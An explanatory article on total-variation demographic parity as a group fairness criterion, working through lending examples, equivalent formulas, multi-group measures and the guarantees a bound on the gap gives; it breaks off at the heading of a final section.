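# Total-variation demographic parity: definition, guarantees and relation to other group fairness criteria

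## Background: predictors, groups and three kinds of fairness criterion

Total-variation demographic parity is a statistical fairness criterion for predictors, the formulas and models that lenders, employers and courts use to estimate something about a person that they cannot yet observe. A predictor meets the criterion when its outputs have nearly the same distribution in two demographic groups. Total variation distance measures how far apart the groups are, as the largest difference between the probabilities that their two distributions give to the same event. The criterion relaxes demographic parity, a common and much-disputed standard in research on algorithmic fairness. The main alternatives are standards based on error rates and on what a given score implies about the person who receives it.

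### A lender, its scores and its applicants

Suppose a lender wants to know which applicants will repay a loan. The true label $Y$ is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not. Nobody knows $Y$ when the applicant applies, but the lender has a record of the applicant's income, debts and past payments. A predictor is a rule that turns this record into an output, here a score $S$ between 0 and 1 that is higher for applicants who seem more likely to repay.

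The lender must still turn each score into a yes or no, so it picks a threshold $t$ and accepts everyone who scores $t$ or more. The decision $D$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, explain why this two-step procedure is so common. If $S$ is the true probability of repayment given the record, the decision rule with the lowest expected cost is a threshold on $S$, and the costs of the two kinds of mistake determine where it lies. When a bad loan costs as much as a good loan earns, the threshold is 1/2. In the textbook's credit example, a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, so the threshold is 6/7, or about 0.86. A change in these costs therefore moves the threshold even if the applicants stay the same.

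Each applicant also belongs to a group $G$, which is 0 or 1. In practice the groups come from categories such as race, sex or religion that discrimination law protects. The base rate of group $g$ is the share of its members whose true label is positive:

$$p_g = \Pr(Y=1 \mid G=g),$$

where the vertical bar means "among those with". Base rates often differ. In lending, according to *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), the historically unprivileged group typically has the larger share of customers who cannot pay. A base rate describes recorded outcomes only, and leaves open whether they reflect past injustice, present circumstances or faulty records.

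The distribution of scores in group $g$, written $P_g$, gives the share of the group that receives each score. The distribution $P_{g,y}$ does the same for the members of group $g$ whose true label is $y$.

Here is a small example with four possible scores and two groups of equal size.

| Score $S$ | Share of group 1 with this score | Share of group 0 with this score | Share of these applicants who repay, in either group |
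|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The base rates follow if one multiplies each group's share at a score by the repayment rate at that score and adds up the results:

$$p_1 = 0.1(0.2) + 0.2(0.4) + 0.3(0.6) + 0.4(0.8) = 0.6,$$
$$p_0 = 0.4(0.2) + 0.3(0.4) + 0.2(0.6) + 0.1(0.8) = 0.4.$$

With a threshold of 0.6, the lender accepts the applicants in the bottom two rows. They make up 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of group 1 and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of group 0.

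### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests for whether a decision-maker, such as a lender, treats two groups fairly. Barocas and colleagues sort these tests into three families. All of them depend only on the joint distribution of group, label and output, and not on how the predictor works inside or why the groups differ.

Independence is the requirement that the output be unrelated to group membership, and it is what most authors mean by demographic parity or statistical parity. For scores it means that $P_1 = P_0$. For decisions it means equal acceptance rates:

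$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=1) = \Pr(D=1 \mid G=0).$$

*Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the open-source Python library Fairlearn, gives an equivalent form of the condition on scores, which requires that for every possible cutoff, the same share of each group scores at or above it. The definition does not use the true label $Y$. Supporters of demographic parity want loans, jobs or university places to go to each group in proportion to its size, on the grounds that the groups have an equal claim to them. According to the guide, this position assumes either that the data misrepresent the world or that they accurately represent an unjust world.

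The lender in the table fails this test, with acceptance rates of 0.7 and 0.3. A lender with perfect foresight would fail it too, because it would accept exactly those who are going to repay, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes this one of its two objections to demographic parity. The other is that a lender could satisfy the criterion by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched.

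They proposed equalised odds instead, which is the standard form of separation. The output must be independent of group among people who have the same true label, so that $P_{1,1} = P_{0,1}$ and $P_{1,0} = P_{0,0}$. For decisions this comes to

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=1) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=0) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

The equation concerns the true positive rate when $y=1$ (the share of good payers whom the lender accepts) and the false positive rate when $y=0$ (the share of bad payers whom it accepts). Supporters of equalised odds want people who will behave alike to face the same chances, so that neither group bears more of the predictor's mistakes. Group membership may still be correlated with the output, but Xu (2026) stresses in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* that the true outcome has to justify the correlation. A predictor that is always correct therefore satisfies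 the criterion. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* concludes that separation suits lending best of the three families. Its weakness is that it relies on $Y$. If past injustice has shaped the recorded outcomes, equal error rates measured against them will not remove it.

Sufficiency turns the condition around. It starts from people with the same score and requires that their true labels be unrelated to their group. The best-known version is calibration within groups, one of three conditions that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set out for a fair risk score. Among members of a group who receive score $s$, a share $s$ must have the positive label:

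$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ that occurs in group } g.$$

The last column of the table shows that the example has this property. Supporters of calibration want a given score to imply the same chance of repayment whoever receives it, so that a loan officer has no reason to treat two applicants with equal scores differently. Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration because it does not require the score to be a probability. For example, if a lender grades applicants from 1 to 10, and the repayment rate at each grade is the same in both groups, the grades satisfy sufficiency. The lender can then make them calibrated by replacing each grade with its repayment rate.

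The counterpart for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, define it by two equalities. Accepted applicants must repay at the same rate in both groups, and refused applicants must also have the same chance of repaying in both groups:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=d, G=1) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid D=d, G=0) \quad \text{for } d=0 \text{ and } d=1.$$

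Usage varies here. Some authors, among them those of *Fairness Metrics* (2020), require only the equality for accepted applicants.

Applying a threshold to a calibrated score does not in general produce decisions with predictive parity, as Benger and Ligett emphasise. In the table, a threshold of 0.6 accepts applicants who score 0.6 and those who score 0.8. Most of the accepted applicants in group 1 score 0.8, while most of those in group 0 score 0.6. Accepted members of group 1 therefore repay more often, even though each score implies the same repayment rate in both groups. Independence and separation do carry over from the score to the decisions. If two groups have identical score distributions, the same share of each group scores above any common threshold, and the same reasoning applies to good payers alone or bad payers alone.

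The best-known dispute over which kind of criterion to use concerns COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts have used to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Here the positive label is reoffending, so a positive prediction harms the person who gets it. Journalists at ProPublica objected that the tool's errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reports from their data that the tool had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend as high risk, compared with 23% of the white ones, which violates separation. But she also found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, as sufficiency requires, and Northpointe, the company behind the tool, defended it on such grounds. *fairmodels* (2021), which describes a software package for detecting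 bias, associates separation with the prisoner's view of fairness, sufficiency with the judge's and independence with society's. The conflict extends beyond COMPAS, because the criteria are in general incompatible when base rates differ.

### Why parity needs a measure

Real predictors rarely satisfy exact independence unless they are trained or adjusted to do so. A score that predicts repayment tends to be higher in the group that repays more often. Even when base rates are equal, the groups' records usually differ in other ways that affect the score, and in any finite set of applicants, chance alone would upset an exact match.

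Withholding group membership from the predictor does not help much either. Barocas and colleagues point out that many features, each only slightly related to group, can together predict it with high accuracy, and that a model can predict a person's gender from a photograph of the retina. The same chapter finds that the distribution of credit scores depends strongly on race in data the US Federal Reserve published on 174,047 people. For COMPAS, Chouldechova puts the total variation distance between the score distributions of Black and white defendants at 24.5%.

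A predictor's departure from demographic parity is usually measured by the rate gap, the difference between two groups' shares of positive decisions at one stated threshold. An online teaching text, *Group Fairness Metrics*, calculates this gap for a model trained on invented hiring data. The model selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, so the largest gap is about 12 percentage points. In credit scoring, *The more the merrier* (2025) calls a score independent "at a threshold" when the two groups' acceptance rates are equal at that threshold.

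Equal acceptance rates at one threshold imply very little about whether the rates are equal at others. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four people. Two belong to one group and score 0.35 and 0.55; the other two score 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, each group has one acceptance, so the rate gap is zero. At a threshold of 0.6, the lower-scoring group has none and the other still has one in two, so the gap is 0.5. Thresholds change in practice, for instance when universities admit different numbers of students from year to year.

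Comparing average scores removes the threshold but loses other information. In another of their examples, one group has five people, four who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, and a second group has six people who all score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 admits everyone in the second group and only one person in the first. Acceptance rates can also be equal when the averages differ. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes two groups that both score well above the threshold, so the decisions are identical however much the scores differ. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) separates "strong" demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution to be equal, from a "weak" form that concerns only averages. The strong form implies the weak one, but the weak form does not imply the strong one.

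The difficulty also arises with real data. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data about employment, penalizing any difference between the average scores of men and women. The averages were almost equal, but the two score distributions still had visibly different shapes.

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, think that requiring parity across the whole distribution is often too strict, at least for predictors of a continuous quantity. It can reduce accuracy substantially, and it constrains parts of the distribution that are irrelevant to the fairness concern. They note that audits of lenders commonly compare approval rates at the cutoffs in use, and they propose requiring parity only at a few chosen thresholds or quantiles. This seems right for a lender with one fixed cutoff and no other use for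 the score. It is much less convincing if the cutoff changes with the cost of funds, if the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, or if it passes the score on to other firms whose decisions it cannot foresee.

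## How the total-variation gap is defined

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave an early formal statement of a parity criterion that compares the whole distribution of outcomes in each group, so it does not depend on a single cutoff. Earlier papers, including some from 2009 and 2010 cited in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018), compared groups' rates of positive decisions.

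Their classifier assigns each person a probability distribution over a set of outcomes and draws the outcome from it. An ordinary classifier, which always gives the same person the same outcome, is the special case in which one outcome has probability 1. Averaging these distributions over the members of a group gives the group's outcome distribution. The classifier satisfies statistical parity up to bias $\varepsilon$ if the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions is at most $\varepsilon$. For the lender's scores, this means

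$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=\frac12\sum_s \left|P_1(s)-P_0(s)\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

The left-hand side is the TV gap, and the inequality is TV demographic parity at level $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives exact demographic parity, while $\varepsilon=1$ rules nothing out. In the lending example, the gap is

$$\tfrac12\left(|0.1-0.4|+|0.2-0.3|+|0.3-0.2|+|0.4-0.1|\right)=\tfrac12(0.8)=0.4 .$$

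The paper's main proposal was that a classifier should treat any two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Dwork and colleagues argued that parity between groups does not by itself make treatment fair. They used the same distance to compare outcome distributions between two individuals and between two groups.

### Equivalent forms

Half the sum of absolute differences equals the largest difference over events, where an event is any set of outputs:

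$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=\max_E\left|P_1(E)-P_0(E)\right| .$$

*Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) restates the 2011 criterion with this version of the distance. In the lending example, the event with the largest difference in probability is a score of 0.6 or more. The acceptance rates at that threshold are 0.7 and 0.3, so the gap is again 0.4.

To see why the two formulas agree, let $A$ be the set of scores that are more common in group 1 than in group 0, which in the example are 0.6 and 0.8. Each distribution adds up to 1, so group 1's excess on $A$ must equal its shortfall on the remaining scores. The sum of absolute differences counts both, so half of it is $P_1(A)-P_0(A)$. No other event gives a larger difference, because adding scores to $A$ or removing scores from it cannot increase the difference. In one of their proofs, Dwork and colleagues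 use this set to replace a classifier that has many outcomes with a yes-or-no classifier that records only whether the outcome lies in $A$, which leaves the gap unchanged.

A third formula subtracts the overlap of the two distributions from 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=1-\sum_s\min\left(P_1(s),P_0(s)\right).$$

Group 1's distribution consists of its overlap with group 0's distribution and its excess on $A$. The probability masses of these two parts sum to 1, so the excess is 1 minus the overlap.

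The overlap also has a meaning in terms of people. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and someone pairs every member of group 1 with a member of group 0 so that as many pairs as possible have equal scores. Ten pairs can match at 0.2, twenty at 0.4, twenty at 0.6 and ten at 0.8. The 40 people left over in group 1 all score 0.6 or 0.8, and the 40 left over in group 0 all score 0.2 or 0.4, so these pairs cannot match. Probabilists call such a pairing a coupling. In general it is a joint distribution of two scores, $S_1$ and $S_0$, whose separate distributions are $P_1$ and $P_0$, and the TV gap is the least probability that the two disagree:

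$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=\min_{\text{couplings}}\Pr(S_1\neq S_0).$$

In any coupling of $S_0$ and $S_1$, the probability that the two differ is at least the total-variation gap. For example, if $S_1$ falls in a set $A$ 40 percentage points more often than $S_0$ does, the two must differ at least 40% of the time.

The last form uses functions $f$ that assign each score a value between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=\max_{0\le f\le 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f(S)\mid G=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(S)\mid G=0]\Big),$$

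where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The difference in brackets equals $\sum_s f(s)\,(P_1(s)-P_0(s))$. It is largest when $f$ is 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, which brings back the event form. One can read $f(s)$ as the probability that the lender accepts an applicant who scores $s$, so this version also covers lenders that decide partly by lot.

Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, prefer to read such functions as utilities, so that $f(s)$ is how much a person values receiving the output $s$. They imagine someone judging a predictor before birth, without knowing their own group, features or tastes. The TV gap is then the largest possible difference between the two groups' expected utilities when utility runs from 0 to 1. Their argument applies to a family of distances, each with its own set of permitted utility functions, so it explains what the total variation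 distance measures but does not show that this distance is the right choice.

### Decisions, classes, scores and chance

For a yes-or-no output, the TV gap is exactly the rate gap. If the acceptance rate is higher in one group by some amount, the refusal rate is lower by the same amount, and half the sum of the two differences is

$$\left|\Pr(D=1\mid G=1)-\Pr(D=1\mid G=0)\right| .$$

Yeom and Tschantz give this as a special case of their definition. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, study groups of people who regularly spend time in the same combination of places. In their loan example, a model approves 40% of such a group and 60% of everyone else, so the TV gap is 0.2. They say the tolerance $\varepsilon$ depends on the application and on policy. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, rates of 60% and 56% would pass,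 while rates of 60% and 52% would fail.

A published rate gap is therefore the TV gap for the decisions, which may be smaller than the TV gap for the scores behind them. With a threshold of 0.6, the lender's decisions and scores both have a gap of 0.4. If the lender raised the threshold to 0.8, it would accept 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, so the gap for decisions would fall to 0.3 while the gap for scores stayed at 0.4.

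Some classifiers have many more outcomes. Dwork and colleagues describe a tracking company that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a bank then used to decide which credit card to show them. Exact parity would require each segment to receive the same share of both groups. When parity is only approximate, small differences in individual segments can add up to a large TV gap. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes spreads group 1 evenly over the first 50 and group 0 evenly over the other 50. The groups' shares differ by only 0.02 in each class, yet the TV gap is 1 because the class always identifies the group. In general, if there are $k$ classes and the largest difference in any class is $\delta$, the gap lies between $\delta$ and $k\delta/2$.

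The distance depends only on whether two outputs are the same, not on how far apart they are. That suits market segments, which have no natural order, but it is awkward for numbers. If the lender raised every 0.80 score in group 1 to 0.81, the gap would increase from 0.4 to 0.5, though few lenders would treat those applicants differently. Yeom and Tschantz use total variation only for categorical outputs. For numerical outputs, they use a distance that accounts for how far apart the values are.

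When scores can take any value between 0 and 1, an integral over the two probability densities $p_1$ and $p_0$ replaces the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=\frac12\int_0^1\left|p_1(s)-p_0(s)\right|ds .$$

The event form is more general because it also works for distributions without a density. In an example from Rychener and colleagues, an employer predicts job candidates' skill from their college grades. Grades match skill exactly for candidates aged 40 or under, so the best predictions for this group are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For older candidates, grades are uninformative and the best prediction is always 1/2. Both groups have the same average prediction. But the event that the prediction is exactly 1/2 has probability 1 among older candidates and 0 among younger ones, so the TV gap is 1, the largest possible.

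The same paper defines statistical parity at level $\varepsilon$ with the Kolmogorov distance, which uses only events of the form "the output is at most $\tau$". By that measure, the two age groups differ by 1/2. Because "statistical parity at level $\varepsilon$" has two meanings in the literature, comparing figures requires knowing which distance each paper uses.

If the predictor is randomised, the probabilities in the definition cover both the choice of a person from the group and the predictor's own random draw. The gap therefore depends only on each group's overall distribution of outcomes, however the chances vary among its members. Suppose a lender tosses a coin for every member of group 1, while in group 0 it accepts half the applicants with certainty and refuses the rest. Both acceptance rates are 1/2, so the gap is zero, but the total-variation distance between the outcome distributions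 of any applicant in group 1 and any applicant in group 0 is 1/2. Dwork and colleagues note a convexity property of total variation, which implies that the gap between groups can never exceed the average distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, though it can be much smaller, as in this example.

### More than two groups

The 2011 definition compares two groups at a time. Dwork and colleagues suggest that one of the two can be everyone outside the group of interest. With several groups, an auditor has to combine the gaps into one figure. The auditor can report the largest gap between any pair of groups, average the gaps over all pairs, or compare each group with the overall distribution $\bar P=\sum_g w_gP_g$, where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population.

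These figures can differ widely. The table gives them for the two equal groups of the lending example and for a population of ten equal groups, nine with score distribution $P_1$ and one with $P_0$.

| Measure | Two groups | Ten groups, one of them different |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise gap | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average pairwise gap | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Largest distance to the overall distribution | 0.2 | 0.36 |
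| Average distance to the overall distribution | 0.2 | 0.072 |

The average pairwise gap is low in the second case because only 9 of the 45 pairs involve the group that differs. Distances to the overall distribution are smaller than pairwise gaps for another reason, which is that each group is part of the population with which the auditor compares it. If $P_{-g}$ is the distribution among everyone outside group $g$, then

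$$\mathrm{TV}(P_g,\bar P)=(1-w_g)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_g,P_{-g}).$$

The distribution for a group that makes up 99% of the population will therefore always be close to the overall distribution. If the auditor also weights the groups by size, a 1% minority adds almost nothing to the result, however differently the predictor treats it.

The largest pairwise gap is the most natural extension of the original criterion, since a bound of $\varepsilon$ on it means that every pair of groups satisfies TV demographic parity at level $\varepsilon$. The largest distance to the overall distribution is a reasonable substitute, as it is never more than the largest pairwise gap and never less than half of it. The averages have no such guarantee. However, a very small group can determine either maximum. *FairSplit* (2026) has a related difficulty. It uses the gaps between pairs to bound a demographic parity gap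 for any number of groups, and its bound multiplies a measure of statistical dependence by a constant that grows as the two smallest groups shrink.

### Differences of scale

Some authors leave out the factor of one half. Han and colleagues propose ABPC, the area between the two groups' probability density curves. It is the integral of the absolute difference between the densities, so it is twice the TV gap and ranges from 0 to 2. An ABPC tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to a TV gap of 0.025.

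The form with functions gives the same doubling if the functions can range from $-1$ to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. The best choice is then 1 on $A$ and $-1$ elsewhere, which adds up the absolute differences without halving them and gives 0.8 for the lending example. In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener and colleagues use both conventions. They define total variation as the largest difference over events, which is at most 1, but then characterise it by functions bounded by 1 in absolute value, which give twice as much. The factor of two doesn't affect whether a predictor has exact parity or which of two predictors is closer to it, but it matters when someone compares a reported figure with a tolerance.

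### Two other uses of the name

In research on causal fairness, "total variation" is a signed difference. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, define it for an outcome $y$ and two values $x_0$ and $x_1$ of a protected attribute as

$$P(y\mid x_1)-P(y\mid x_0).$$

*Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) treats this signed difference and demographic parity as the same thing. For a yes-or-no outcome, the difference changes sign when $y$ is replaced with the opposite outcome, and its absolute value is the rate gap, which equals the total variation distance. With three or more outcomes, each has its own signed difference, and the distance is half the sum of their absolute values. Absolute values don't show which group is worse off, so Berarducci and colleagues prefer to compare averages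 when the outcome is a number.

Research in this field aims to break the difference down by cause. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) separates the effect of the protected attribute from spurious differences, which arise because some background factor is associated with both the attribute and the outcome. The effect of the attribute has a direct part and an indirect part, which passes through other characteristics that the attribute influences. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates this with COMPAS. Race might affect the score directly or through a defendant's prior criminal record, for instance if judges are stricter with some defendants for the same act. Birthplace is a background factor associated with race that may also affect the score.

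A formula in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, shows how the parts add up. Let $W$ be a person's record, and let $D_0$ be the decision the person would have received as a member of group 0. Let $D_{0,W_1}$ be the decision they would have received as a member of group 0 but with the record they would have had in group 1. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr(D=1\mid G=1)-\Pr(D=1\mid G=0)
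&=\left[\Pr(D_0=1\mid G=1)-\Pr(D_0=1\mid G=0)\right]\\
&\quad+\left[\Pr(D_{0,W_1}=1\mid G=1)-\Pr(D_0=1\mid G=1)\right]\\
&\quad+\left[\Pr(D=1\mid G=1)-\Pr(D_{0,W_1}=1\mid G=1)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the spurious part, which compares the people in the two groups as if all of them belonged to group 0. The second is the indirect part, which changes only the record, and the third is the direct part, which changes group membership itself. All other terms cancel when the three brackets are added.

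The left-hand side requires only data on groups and decisions, but the three parts also require a causal diagram, and the choice of diagram can decide the result. Berarducci and colleagues used census data to analyse the difference between men and women in the probability of a low income. They first treated education as the background factor and working hours as the characteristic that gender influences. The total difference was about 19 percentage points, of which the direct effect of gender made up about 16. They then treated native country and position in the household as the background factors, and hours and occupation as the characteristics that gender influences. The total was similar, at 17 points, but 97% of it was spurious, nearly all due to household position. Gender itself therefore appears to explain most of the disparity under the first diagram and almost none under the second.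 Even with an agreed diagram, the data may not determine the three parts exactly, so Rho and colleagues calculate ranges for them.

The other use comes from bias tests of generative models. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) attached a photograph of a supposed user to a request for a short story about an imaginary person, and recorded attributes of the main character such as occupation. For each occupation, they calculated the share of stories featuring it that went to each user group. They took the total variation distance between these shares and equal shares, divided it by its maximum, $1-1/k$ for $k$ groups, and averaged the results. On a scale from 0 to 100, the scores for gender ranged from about 14 to 48 across 20 models.

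These scores are distances between distributions over groups, given an output, whereas the TV gap is a distance between distributions over outputs, given a group. The two agree on what counts as perfect parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves a version of this for yes-or-no decisions: acceptance rates are equal exactly when each group's share of the acceptances equals its share of the population. The two measures can differ greatly when parity is not perfect. Suppose there are equal numbers of stories for men and women, and 2% of those for men and 1% of those for women are about a mechanic. Two thirds of the mechanic stories are then for men, and the normalised distance is 1/3, or 33 on the scale of 100, while the rate gap is only 0.01. An occupation that appears in only one story would score 100 by the same formula.

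## What a bound on the gap guarantees

Before a score affects anyone, the lender may apply a threshold to it, use it to set an interest rate or pass it on to another firm. If each step depends on the score alone, none of them can increase the TV gap.

### Further processing cannot widen the gap

Post-processing is any rule, possibly random, that turns a predictor's output into a further output without using other information about the person. Let $K(b\mid s)$ be the probability that the rule turns score $s$ into output $b$. The share of group $g$ that ends up with output $b$ is then

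$$Q_g(b)=\sum_s K(b\mid s)\,P_g(s).$$

The rule $K$ is the same for both groups, which gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{TV}(Q_1,Q_0)&=\frac12\sum_b\Big|\sum_s K(b\mid s)\,\big(P_1(s)-P_0(s)\big)\Big|\\
&\le\frac12\sum_s\sum_b K(b\mid s)\,\big|P_1(s)-P_0(s)\big|\\
&=\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The third holds because the probabilities $K(b\mid s)$ add up to 1 over all outputs $b$.

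The pairing of applicants from the previous section gives the same result without algebra. Of the 100 pairs in the lending example, 60 have equal scores. If the lender applies its rule to both members of each pair, using the same random draw if the rule is random, those 60 pairs also get equal outputs. At most 40 pairs can get different outputs, so the gap after processing is at most 0.4. It can be smaller because a rule may treat different scores alike. For example, accepting everyone reduces the gap to zero.

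Dwork and colleagues point out that their own condition, which requires similar people to be treated similarly, also has this property. In their example, a tracking company assigns people to market segments and a bank uses the segments. Only the tracking company has to be trustworthy, because nothing the bank does with the segments can undo the guarantee.

The inequality also applies to the predictor itself, which is a rule for processing a person's record. The TV gap of any predictor that uses only these records is therefore at most the TV distance between the two groups' distributions of records. This is one reason del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, propose changing the records when a company cannot or will not change its classifier. A particular predictor's gap can be far below this limit, because a full record usually reveals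 much more about group membership than a single score does.

### Acceptance rates and payoffs

If the TV gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the two groups' acceptance rates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every threshold. The same bound holds if the lender accepts only a middle band of scores, or accepts applicants at random with a probability that depends on the score, so it can be guaranteed without knowing the rule in advance.

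Many decisions are not a plain yes or no. Let $u(s)$ be the payoff to an applicant who scores $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The form of the distance that uses functions gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[u(S)\mid G=1]-\mathbb{E}[u(S)\mid G=0]\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

For a payoff on another scale, the limit is $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values. A lender might offer \$0, \$2,000, \$5,000 and \$10,000 to applicants who score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. The average offer is \$5,900 in group 1 and \$2,600 in group 0. The difference of \$3,300 is within the limit of 0.4 × \$10,000 = \$4,000.

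No smaller limit would hold for every rule, because accepting exactly the scores that are more common in group 1 always produces a difference in acceptance rates equal to the TV gap. In the lending example, this rule is a threshold at 0.6, but in other cases it can be one that no lender would adopt. If group 1 had the larger share at 0.2 and 0.6 and the smaller share at 0.4 and 0.8, the rule would accept people who score 0.2 and refuse people who score 0.8. The TV gap may therefore overstate the worst case for a firm that only uses thresholds.

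Checking the difference in expected payoff between the groups for every payoff function with values between 0 and 1 is equivalent to checking the TV gap, as Rychener and colleagues prove in terms of utility. But each comparison applies the same utility function to both groups. If a loan is worth more to members of group 0, perhaps because other lenders turn them away, equal score distributions do not imply equal expected utility.

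Survey researchers use the same bound. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million fictional profiles of Korean adults with the official population register. They divided both into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, and found a total variation distance of 0.0181. The share of any subgroup built from these cells therefore differs by at most 1.81 percentage points between the profiles and the register. The difference is exactly that large for the subgroup made up of all cells over-represented in the profiles. Song and Hong compare the figure with the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people.

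### Guessing the group from the score

The TV gap also determines how well someone could guess an applicant's group from the score. A guesser who answers "group 1" for scores in a set $B$, and "group 0" for all others, is wrong about a share $1-P_1(B)$ of group 1 and a share $P_0(B)$ of group 0. The average of the two is the balanced error, which gives the groups equal weight whatever their sizes:

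$$\tfrac12\big[1-P_1(B)+P_0(B)\big]=\tfrac12\big[1-\big(P_1(B)-P_0(B)\big)\big].$$

The best guesser chooses $B$ to make $P_1(B)-P_0(B)$ as large as possible, and the largest value is the TV gap. The least possible balanced error is therefore

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)}{2}.$$

del Barrio and colleagues prove this identity for guesses from a person's whole record, and the argument for scores is the same. It matters to them because they call an algorithm fair when nobody can infer the protected attribute from its outcome.

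With a gap of 0.4, the lowest possible balanced error is 0.3. The guesser reaches it by answering "group 1" for scores of 0.6 and 0.8, which is wrong for the 30% of group 1 who score lower and the 30% of group 0 who score 0.6 or more. With a gap of 0.05, the best guesser would be wrong 47.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Auditors can also use the identity to estimate the gap from how well a trained classifier guesses the group.

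These figures are ordinary error rates only if the groups are equally large. If group 0 made up 10% of applicants, always guessing "group 1" would be right 90% of the time. Knowing the score would not improve on this, because even among applicants who score 0.2, where group 0 is most over-represented, 9 out of 13 would belong to group 1. The TV gap would still be 0.4.

### What a single outcome can reveal

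Dwork and colleagues drew two conclusions from a bound of $\varepsilon$ on the gap. The first is that every set of outcomes has nearly the same probability in both groups, which is correct and restates the event form of the distance. The second is about inference in the other direction. For every set of outcomes $O$, they state that

$$\big|\Pr(G=1\mid S\in O)-\Pr(G=0\mid S\in O)\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

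so that an outcome would reveal almost nothing about a person's group.

This is false for rare outcomes. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and a bank offers a premium card to 1% of group 1 and a standard card to everyone else. The TV gap is 0.01, but anyone with a premium card must belong to group 1, so the left-hand side of the inequality is 1, a hundred times the supposed limit. The inequality also fails when the groups differ in size, even with exact parity. If 90% of people belong to group 1, the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and their difference is 0.8, although an observer learns nothing about group membership from the outcome.

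A weaker statement does hold for groups of equal size. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two probabilities is

$$\frac{|P_1(O)-P_0(O)|}{P_1(O)+P_0(O)}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2\Pr(S\in O)}.$$

The original claim is therefore right for any set of outcomes that at least half the population receives. The limit rises for rarer sets and reaches 1 for the premium card.

One can also average over outcomes. If $\Pr(S=s)$ is the share of all people who receive outcome $s$, then

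$$\sum_s\Pr(S=s)\,\big|\Pr(G=1\mid S=s)-\Pr(G=0\mid S=s)\big|=\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0),$$

because $\Pr(S=s)$ is half of $P_1(s)+P_0(s)$ and cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule. In the lending example, each score goes to a quarter of all applicants. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.6 at the scores 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.2 at the scores 0.4 and 0.6, so the average is 0.4.

A small gap thus limits the share of people whose outcomes strongly indicate their group. At most a share $\varepsilon/c$ of the population can receive an outcome for which the difference is $c$ or more. A difference of 0.5 means that the outcome makes one group three times as likely as the other. With a gap of 0.01, at most 2% of people can receive an outcome with a difference of 0.5 or more, but the gap does not limit how much those people's outcomes reveal about their group.

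### Small differences and large ratios

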